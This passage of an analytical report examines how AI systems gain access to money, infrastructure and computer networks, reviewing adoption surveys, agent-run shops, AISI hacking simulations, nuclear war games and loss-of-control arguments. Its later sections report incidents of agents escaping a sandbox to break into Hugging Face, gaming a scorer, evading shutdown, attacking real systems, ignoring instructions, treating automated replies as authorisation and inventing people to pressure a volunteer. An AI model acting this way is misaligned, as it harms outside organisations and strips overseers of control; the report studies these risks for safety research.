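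People also decided what most of these programs could reach. Knight connected its servers to the market, and CrowdStrike's customers installed Falcon. NotPetya spread further than its victims had allowed, but it used only methods its developers had built into it. These cases are therefore good evidence that the access and methods people give a program can be enough for it to cause great damage. They are much weaker evidence about what an intelligent system might obtain for itself.

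The comparison with computer worms may exaggerate the danger from AI in one respect. A worm is small enough to run on any computer it infects, but John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted by AP, points out that the most capable AI models need massive data centres just to run. An AI system that tried to spread in the same way would therefore find far fewer computers that could run it.

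The record is also too reassuring about AI, because none of the six systems changed its behaviour when people tried to stop it, whereas the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 looked for ways around barriers. When experts found a way to remove the Morris worm from one computer, the same method worked on the next. Once Knight's staff had stopped the orders, its servers did not send them to the market by another route. AP reports a warning by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that a network of AI bots could cause billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya had already done that in 2017, but a network of AI bots might be harder to stop.

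## How AI systems gain access to money and infrastructure

Most of the programs in those accidents could reach only what people had connected them to, as is true of most AI systems in ordinary business. A company that wants an AI agent to order supplies gives it an email address, a list of suppliers and perhaps a payment card. People usually have a sensible reason for each connection, and they can make it without thinking of it as giving power to a machine.

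### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. About 18% of firms had done so between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper. The share was about 22% in July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Older figures are much lower, partly because the Bureau used to ask only about AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

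Large firms are more likely than smaller ones to use AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) charted the Census Bureau's October data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. Use within a firm is often narrow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

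AI agents are a better sign of access, because they take actions as well as answer questions. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling up its use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%.

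Estimates of AI use among small businesses vary widely depending on which firms are surveyed. The Census Bureau found that fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees used AI. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 business owners who had been through its own training programme and found that 86% used it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption reaches 86 pc among US small businesses* (2026). Only 18% of the AI users in that survey had agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

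Neither the Census figure nor McKinsey's measures AI systems' permissions. The Census counts a firm whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails the same way as a firm whose agent pays suppliers. McKinsey's "scaling" describes how widely an organisation uses agents, but a widely used agent may only read documents. About 74% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey had no formal policy on how employees may use AI, so many owners may not know what their staff have connected it to. Individual deployments are better evidence of what AI systems are allowed to do.

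### Company accounts

In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its language model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, filled the fridge and posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real messages.

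The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with better results. Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools, including a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. It could create payment links for customers, but Anthropic withheld the means to pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it quoted them.

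Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A company that has one agent approve another's spending may therefore get much less protection than it would from having a person approve it.

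People still had to rescue the business. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal persuaded a similar vending agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

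Claudius controlled little more than a few fridges, so none of these mistakes cost much. Andon Labs gave an agent more to control in 2026, when it opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco. The agent, Luna, which also runs on Claude, received $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the goods, prices and opening hours. People signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). By August the shop had made sales but no profit.

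### Code and rented computing power

An AI system that writes code gains indirect access to whatever the finished program controls. In McKinsey's survey, 31% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling coding agents. Across organisations of all sizes, 32% said they had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it with such agents, rising to 38% in energy and materials. Tinkoff and colleagues do not say what this software does, and much of it may be office software with no link to a mine or power station.

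OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows how an AI system gets access to computing power along with code. When OpenAI released Codex in May 2025, it did each task in a separate closed environment on OpenAI's servers. It could edit a copy of the customer's code and run programs to test it without asking permission, and the customer then decided whether to accept the changes. Codex had no internet connection while it worked, but less than three weeks later OpenAI let customers turn one on.

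Codex could not rent more servers for itself in this arrangement. A customer could let an agent do so by giving it the password to a cloud computing account, and the account's spending cap would then be the main limit. Some payment schemes don't require an account. With x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, a program requests a service, receives a price and pays in digital currency. Someone still has to put money in the program's wallet, unless the program can earn or steal it.

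### Payments and trading

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 other companies. It relies on "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what a customer has authorised. A customer who is present signs for the exact goods and price, but one who will be away can sign instructions in advance, such as to buy two concert tickets if they cost less than $200. The agent can then complete the purchase alone. OpenAI's checkout in ChatGPT, launched the same month with the payment company Stripe, was more restrictive, requiring the customer to confirm each order.

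A signed mandate could have prevented the unrequested purchase by OpenAI's Operator if the shop refused orders without one. A mandate helps less when the instruction itself is bad. The program that sold E-mini contracts in 2010 followed its owner's instructions, and a signature would not have made them safer.

Some language models already trade without a person approving each decision. In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest. The models chose what to trade, how much to stake and when to sell, while people supplied the accounts and chose the market. Four of the six had lost money when the contest ended in early November. The $60,000 at stake was tiny compared with the losses at Knight Capital, whose servers lost that much in less than half a second.

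### Power and water

AI can help to run infrastructure without controlling any equipment. At Diablo Canyon, California's only working nuclear power station, the utility PG&E has introduced a generative AI tool that searches and summarises technical documents. The tool can find a maintenance procedure by itself, but a person has to read the procedure and carry it out. Similarly, if a waterworks used such a tool to look up chemical doses, an operator would still have to apply them. The water would be safe as long as the operator noticed any wrong answers, but operators become less likely to notice an error after seeing many correct answers.

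Some AI systems control machinery directly, but these are mostly narrower software. In 2018 Google let a machine-learning system adjust the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes the system chose new settings, which the local controls checked against safety limits before applying. Operators could take over at any time. This software had far more direct access to machinery than the tool at Diablo Canyon, although it could only manage cooling. Engineers grant access in such cases because the task is narrow and they can list the safe settings. They may even be less willing to grant it to a system with broader abilities.

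### Robots

Driverless cars are probably the most familiar robots that act on their own in public. By April 2025, the American company Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week. Software sets each car's route and speed, while people clean and repair the cars and respond to requests for help when the software can't determine what to do. When a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action in December 2025, so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that some stood in the road waiting for a reply. Human checks may therefore fail when every car needs one at the same time, even if they work well for one car at a time.

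*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), treats robots under hostile control as the greater danger. Millions of robots are in use, counting cars and drones, and many may share a weakness. In the paper's most detailed scenario, an enemy state or a misaligned AGI directs drones and vehicles carrying explosives at fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads to keep out emergency services. The attack endangers a million people and disrupts a third of US container shipping capacity.

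That attack would require a capable planner, human or machine, but a faulty update could do harm without one. If a manufacturer sent a faulty update to all its cars as quickly as CrowdStrike sent its file, the cars could stop in the middle of the road and block ambulances. An update could do less damage through a factory arm bolted to the floor. For this reason, Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and powerful onboard computers, and they favour specialised designs.

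### People who work for pay

An agent with money can hire people to do physical work instead of using a robot. The agent Luna advertised jobs at Andon Market, held interviews and hired two people. When Andon Labs opened a café, the lead agent also advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers on its own, according to Fortune (2026).

Andon Labs kept the legal power of an employer. It formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so no one's livelihood depends on Luna, the AI store manager, alone. In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna recommended the dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy, and people reviewed and carried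 out the decision.

Workers can also catch an agent's mistakes. At an Andon Labs café in Stockholm, the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode (Willison, 2026). The baristas could see the problem because they knew what the eggs were for. Someone hired only to collect a parcel and deliver it would be much less likely to notice a mistake.

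### Why access tends to grow

Companies give AI systems more access mainly because it saves money. In McKinsey's survey, 41% of respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chain management said it had cut costs there. Requiring a person to approve every order limits those savings, particularly if the system could otherwise work through the night. Once the system has placed a thousand orders without trouble, its manager has a good reason to stop checking the small ones.

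Competition adds to the pressure to give AI systems access. A shop that has a person approve each price change may lose customers to one whose agent changes prices every minute. Even a company that expects trouble can decide to go first. The founders of Andon Labs wrote that AI-run businesses are coming regardless and that they would rather run one first while monitoring it closely, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). In their own trials, Claudius could not pay a supplier in the version Anthropic described in December 2025, but Luna had a company card by April 2026. The founders gave Luna the card partly to find out what would go wrong, so this is weaker evidence of what companies with something to lose would do.

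Access is also hard to take back. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026), 78% of small firms that use AI said that limiting their access to it would slow their growth, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. The Chamber is a business lobby and has an interest in that answer, but removing AI can disrupt a firm. A firm that has dismissed its buyers can disconnect its AI purchasing agent in a minute, but it may need months to hire and train replacements. When a cyberattack disabled Maersk's computers in 2017, the company could fall back on manual work only because it still had the staff.

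Continued growth is not guaranteed. In McKinsey's latest survey, the share of smaller organisations scaling agents did not rise, and about 20% of all respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI. Only 37% said AI had any effect on operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. If companies grant access mainly to save money, those that find no savings may stop granting it.

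### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues expect such pressures to eventually outweigh any caution companies show at first. Society would then reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a loss of control needs only a trigger. People could bring this about by connecting an advanced AI system to something critical, because they misjudged it or feared falling behind. The system could also do so itself, for example by exploiting a security weakness to reach resources nobody meant it to have.

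They argue that a loss of control would then be highly likely:

1. The trigger is a malfunction, which may be misalignment or an ordinary fault.
2. To avoid a loss of control for good, the system would have to work without any such malfunction for as long as it was in service.
3. Nobody can prove in advance that it will, because many faults are unknown until they occur.
4. Each change in the system's abilities or access creates a new opportunity for failure, so "every deployment is a roll of the dice".

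The second step is doubtful, because most malfunctions are not serious enough to cause a loss of control. The report's example of an ordinary fault is an old language model that explained the word "distribute" when asked about the odd string "SolidGoldMagicarp". A system that is almost certain to malfunction in some way may still be unlikely to malfunction disastrously. The conclusion depends on the chance of a disastrous malfunction, which Stix and her co-authors do not estimate.

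The chance of a disastrous malfunction also depends on the length of the period. If the annual chance *p* is constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such malfunction in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The values of *p* below are illustrative.

| Annual chance | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
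| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

If the annual chance of failure stays constant, failure eventually becomes highly likely, but that could take a few decades or several thousand years. The annual chance may also fall if engineers learn from small faults. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance never reaches 2%.

Nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent. For about 70 years, the United States and Russia have had arsenals that a mistake could set off, but none has. This shows that a dangerous arrangement can last for decades, but it is weak evidence that the risk is low, because even with a 1% annual chance of disaster, there would be about a 50% chance of 70 years without one.

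Stix and colleagues rely partly on the precautionary principle, under which people who cannot show they are safe should act as if they are not. That may be a sensible rule for deciding what to connect, but it isn't evidence that failure is probable. They also accept that strong safeguards might keep a loss of control "suspended" indefinitely.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any malfunction. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of this work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to do what people wanted, and people would have less power to object.

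The process reinforces itself, because companies that replaced their staff would grow faster and could spend more on lobbying, and a government that depended on their taxes would be inclined to make the rules they asked for. The AI systems would need a great deal of skill, enough to replace most workers. They would not have to plan the outcome, deceive anyone or seize anything, because people would give them access to money and infrastructure one reasonable decision at a time. Kulveit and his co-authors think that the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and so in an existential catastrophe.

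The main objection to the idea of gradual disempowerment is that people would still own the AI systems. If a system does what its owners want, they can tell it to stop, or ask it to warn them if they are losing influence and suggest what to do. On this view, gradual disempowerment would require either misaligned systems, which are already a familiar problem, or owners who ignored good advice for decades.

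Ownership is a weaker protection than the objection implies. Most people own very little of any company, so the systems could obey their owners perfectly while everyone else lost influence. An owner who saw the danger might also be unable to act alone, since a firm that went back to human staff would have higher costs than its rivals. States that rely on oil revenue offer a partial test of whether people lose influence when institutions need them less, because their governments depend less on taxpayers. Many are autocratic, but Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

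Little evidence so far suggests that AI is replacing workers on the scale the argument requires. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of the owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce. Managers also tend to expect more workforce reductions than occur. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, about double the share that reported a reduction in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 39% expected a reduction.

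## Experiments that vary an AI system's ability or its access

Companies tend to give more capable AI systems more access, so researchers can't use deployment data to separate the effect of ability from the effect of access. They could separate the two in an experiment by testing a weak system and a capable one, each with little access and then with wide access, and measuring the harm in all four combinations. The table shows four patterns they might find, with illustrative percentages for the share of runs that end in serious harm.

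| Pattern | Weak system, little access | Weak system, wide access | Capable system, little access | Capable system, wide access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access decides | 5% | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| Ability decides | 5% | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| Harm requires both | 5% | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| Either is enough | 5% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

"Either is enough" could describe a capable system that starts with little access and obtains the rest itself. Researchers who compared the two systems only with wide access could not tell "ability decides" from "harm requires both", because they would find 5% and 60% in either case. Most published experiments have this limitation because they vary ability or access but not both. Many compare several models with the same access, while tests of security controls usually restrict what a single model may do.

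### Different models on the same network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how far AI models can get in attacking simulated company networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

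A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. But the later version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on the technology that runs industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

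AISI told the models to attack simulated networks and gave them a way in. The results therefore show what a model can do once it is inside a network, but not whether it could have got in without that help. The networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

These tests did vary one kind of means, computing power. AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and recorded their progress as they used them. The same model got further with more tokens, and AISI expects that Mythos Preview would have gone further still with more than 100 million. More tokens let a model reason for longer and try more often, but unlike a password, they don't give it a new way to reach the outside world.

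The models differed much more in Zero Energy, a harder simulation with stronger security and no planted weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so most attackers could afford one.

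Ability decided whether a model succeeded here, but the conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and no security staff were watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they had no passwords. If Astra had started outside the network, as AISI planned, it might have failed at the first barrier.

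Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also expects models as capable as Astra at hacking to become available with open weights during 2027. Anyone with enough hardware could then run one without the developer's filters, which makes tests with the safeguards off more relevant.

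In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, found a much smaller gap between Astra and Sol on shorter tasks. Astra succeeded at 100% of network attack challenges on average, compared with 94% for Sol. A gap like that can grow over a long attack. If a system succeeds at each step 94% of the time and can't retry, it will complete 32 steps only about 14% of the time (0.94³² ≈ 0.14), compared with 100% for a system that never fails.

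However, the two models were almost equal at avoiding detection, with 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. Astra also never successfully attacked Irregular's fully hardened targets. Simulations without defenders may therefore exaggerate how much more dangerous the better attacker would be on a monitored network.

### Attacks that nobody requested

In September 2026 AISI reported on tests of whether AI models would attack targets they had not been assigned. All the targets were simulated, and AISI ran the tests without the cyber classifiers that normally block such activity by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install, as the makers of NotPetya did. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).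 The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the still older GPT-5.5 in none.

These percentages mix ability with inclination, since a model that often tried to attack but rarely succeeded would score low. OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra is less inclined to overstep than Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra's behaviour raised about half as many serious warnings as Sol's. Both findings could be right, because Astra may behave better on ordinary coding work but worse in security tests, or it may finish more of the attacks it begins. To find out which, researchers would have to compare attempts as well as completed attacks.

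AISI also narrowed what Astra was permitted to do without changing what it could access. The rewritten instructions said that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. OpenAI's Operator had similarly gone beyond its instructions when it made the unrequested purchase.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Asking first makes a system safer only if the request is read by someone who can refuse it.

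AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. But AISI had already seen agents act against real people and organisations when it compared seven models over 122 runs.

### Knowledge without practical skill

Some kinds of harm require physical work, so an AI system's knowledge is useful only if someone can carry out its advice. Language models now outperform experts on some written tests of biology, including questions about planning and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether this ability helps novices in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to a group with AI help or a group with only the internet, and gave both groups the same tasks, which modelled part of the work of producing a virus.

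Of the 77 novices with AI help, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's. The result is therefore compatible with AI help cutting the chance of success to about a fifth, making no difference or nearly tripling it.

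Results for the individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. In cell culture (growing living cells in a dish), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

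The study was better designed than these wide ranges might suggest. The team registered its plan in advance and recruited more people than earlier hands-on studies, which had involved ten at most. The ranges are wide because so few people in either group succeeded. Everyone had a working laboratory, which a real novice would first have to find, yet 94% did not complete the core sequence. Most likely, they lacked practical skill and the models of mid-2025 could not make up for it.

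AI models have improved greatly since then, so the trial can't show how much a current one would help a beginner. Its results also don't apply to trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might gain more from good advice.

### Authority without good judgement

An AI system that already has the authority to launch a missile can do so just by deciding to, without a physical body or a stolen password. Researchers can't test such a system with real weapons, so they have language models play governments in simulated crises.

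*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study in which eight agents running on the same model played eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the agents chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The team tested five models in three scenarios, which began peacefully, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

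GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, was the most aggressive model. It had the same simulated weapons as the others, and there is little reason to think it had less knowledge than the finished GPT-4. The difference in their behaviour probably came from training, which affects how a system tends to act as well as what it can do.

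The models from that study are now obsolete. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one model fired a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for battlefields. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave in to its opponent or withdrew.

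Payne's models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and tried to deceive them, so their readiness to use nuclear weapons did not come from misunderstanding the game. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. If this happened outside a game, a model that was cautious in months of exercises might still be dangerous in a crisis with an ultimatum. But the two studies can't show whether more capable models are more warlike, because Payne changed the rules and scenarios as well as the models.

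A simulation also can't show how often a model would start a real war. Nobody dies in it, and a model may respond as if the crisis were a game to win or a story that needs a dramatic ending. The researcher decides that a nuclear strike is available and that it launches as soon as the model chooses it, whereas real launch procedures involve officers who may refuse. Neither study measured the effect of access, which would have required running the same crises with the nuclear option removed or with a person approving each launch.

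### The missing two-way experiment

In AISI's simulations, the models started with a little access and had to turn it into control of a whole network, and the more capable models were far better at this. In the crisis games, the models had full authority from the start, so one bad decision was enough. This fits the view that ability matters most when a system has to gain access for itself, and much less when people have already granted it. But the experiments tested different models on different tasks, and we have no common scale for comparing the harm of a simulated missile launch with that of a stolen network password.

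AISI may soon have part of the missing evidence. Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If AISI runs a weaker and a stronger model from both positions, it will have all four combinations of ability and access for one type of attack.

An experiment on the wider question could use a simulated electricity company, where researchers can measure harm as the number of customers without power multiplied by the hours they go without it. It would need:

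- two models that differ in ability but had similar safety training, so that a difference in inclination isn't mistaken for a difference in skill;
- two levels of granted access, such as permission to read the control system's data and permission to change its settings;
- ordinary tasks that a model might get wrong, and separate runs in which the researchers instruct it to cause a blackout;
- a record of any access that the model obtained for itself;
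- defenders who can respond, since a blackout that engineers end in a minute is not a catastrophe.

The researchers could then calculate the interaction between ability and access, which is how much more difference ability makes when access is wide:

interaction = (capable, wide − weak, wide) − (capable, little − weak, little)

With the illustrative figures in the first table, the interaction is zero if access alone or ability alone determines whether harm occurs, +55 percentage points if harm requires both, and −55 if either is enough. A positive result would mean that restricting access protects people more when the system is more capable, and a negative one would mean that capable systems get around the restriction.

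Measuring this takes many runs, because the errors in four rates add up. With ten runs of each combination, the number AISI used for The Last Ones, the margin of error could be as large as 62 percentage points, enough to hide even an interaction of 55 points. With 100 runs of each, it would be at most about 20 points. At $429 a run, GPT-6 Astra's median cost for solving Zero Energy, those 400 runs would cost about $172,000. Building a convincing mock electricity company and paying people to defend it 400 times would probably cost far more.

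## Incidents in which AI agents did damage or entered systems

Incidents outside the laboratory can show how an AI agent got its access, although nobody controlled the agent's ability and access for comparison. People may have given the access on purpose or left it open by mistake, or the agent may have obtained it itself.

### Damage through access that people had given

In the two best-known cases from 2025, the agents already had all the access they needed. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, and OpenAI's Operator made an unrequested purchase.

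Stix and colleagues class both cases as deviation, the mildest of their three degrees, because the harm was far below the national-level threshold and easy to contain. They worry that calling such events loss of control would be "crying wolf". Other definitions of loss of control are broader. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal counts any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would include both cases.

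Similar cases occurred in ordinary use in November 2026. A Meta employee noticed that Muse, the company's AI agent, had read a private message in the encrypted app Signal, although the employee did not recall giving it access to other apps. Reuters found more than 24 internal posts about Muse's unprompted actions, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Meta called the incidents isolated and blamed several on hallucination, in which an agent makes things up.

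The same article reports that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to open employees' email, calendars and other apps at the company NewCore. One agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own. The instructions did not stop it, but a technical barrier kept all the attempts from reaching any data. NewCore has an interest in such findings because it sells security for AI agents.

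### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

The agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 started with much less access. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, and had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed virtual computer without an internet connection. OpenAI gave the agents one connection out of the sandbox, to a shared internal service that supplied software packages and could itself reach the internet.

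OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents used that connection to turn the service into a message board, reach the internet through it and then break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

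The evaluation organisation METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many were stuck on impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

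Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found each answer, and they broke into Hugging Face's servers mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Some agents recognised that the attack was unethical and refused to take part, while others noticed that it was outside their task and continued anyway. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation. In AISI's simulated attacks, Astra similarly mistook an automated reply for approval.

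The agents were also hard to shut out. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5 and rebuilt the package service, but by July 8 the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop the test runs. The incident was therefore mild but persistent, a combination that Stix and colleagues' graph cannot show.

METR's figures are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from the report. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, writes that the agents under investigation tried to disguise their cheating but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

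### Internet access left open or switched on

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, out of 141,006, in which the company's model Claude entered the real systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left internet access open, so Claude entered these systems without breaking out of a sandbox. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet connection.

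The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and continued. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but talked itself out of it. It published harmful software on a public site, and the software ran on 15 real systems.
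- An unnamed research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

This pattern fits the idea that newer models behave better, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from it because the three situations also differed. Claude needed only basic techniques for the break-ins, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed them.

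Mythos 5 also tried to raise money for a phone number, which it treated as necessary for getting the email address it needed to publish its software. It tried several methods, all of which failed, and then found a free email provider. Each step served its assigned task, much as Bengio describes a system forming its own subgoals.

AISI gave its agents internet access so that its tests would show what a capable attacker could do. In 10 of its 122 runs (about 8%), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

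The average of 8% conceals large differences between the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are a poor guide to ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters, and faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. It is unclear from the figures whether the five other models lacked the ability or the tendency to act this way.

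The rate in Anthropic's review was far lower, about one run in 23,500. Access probably explains most of the difference, because most of Anthropic's tests really were sealed off, while every AISI agent could use the internet.

### Break-ins during ordinary research

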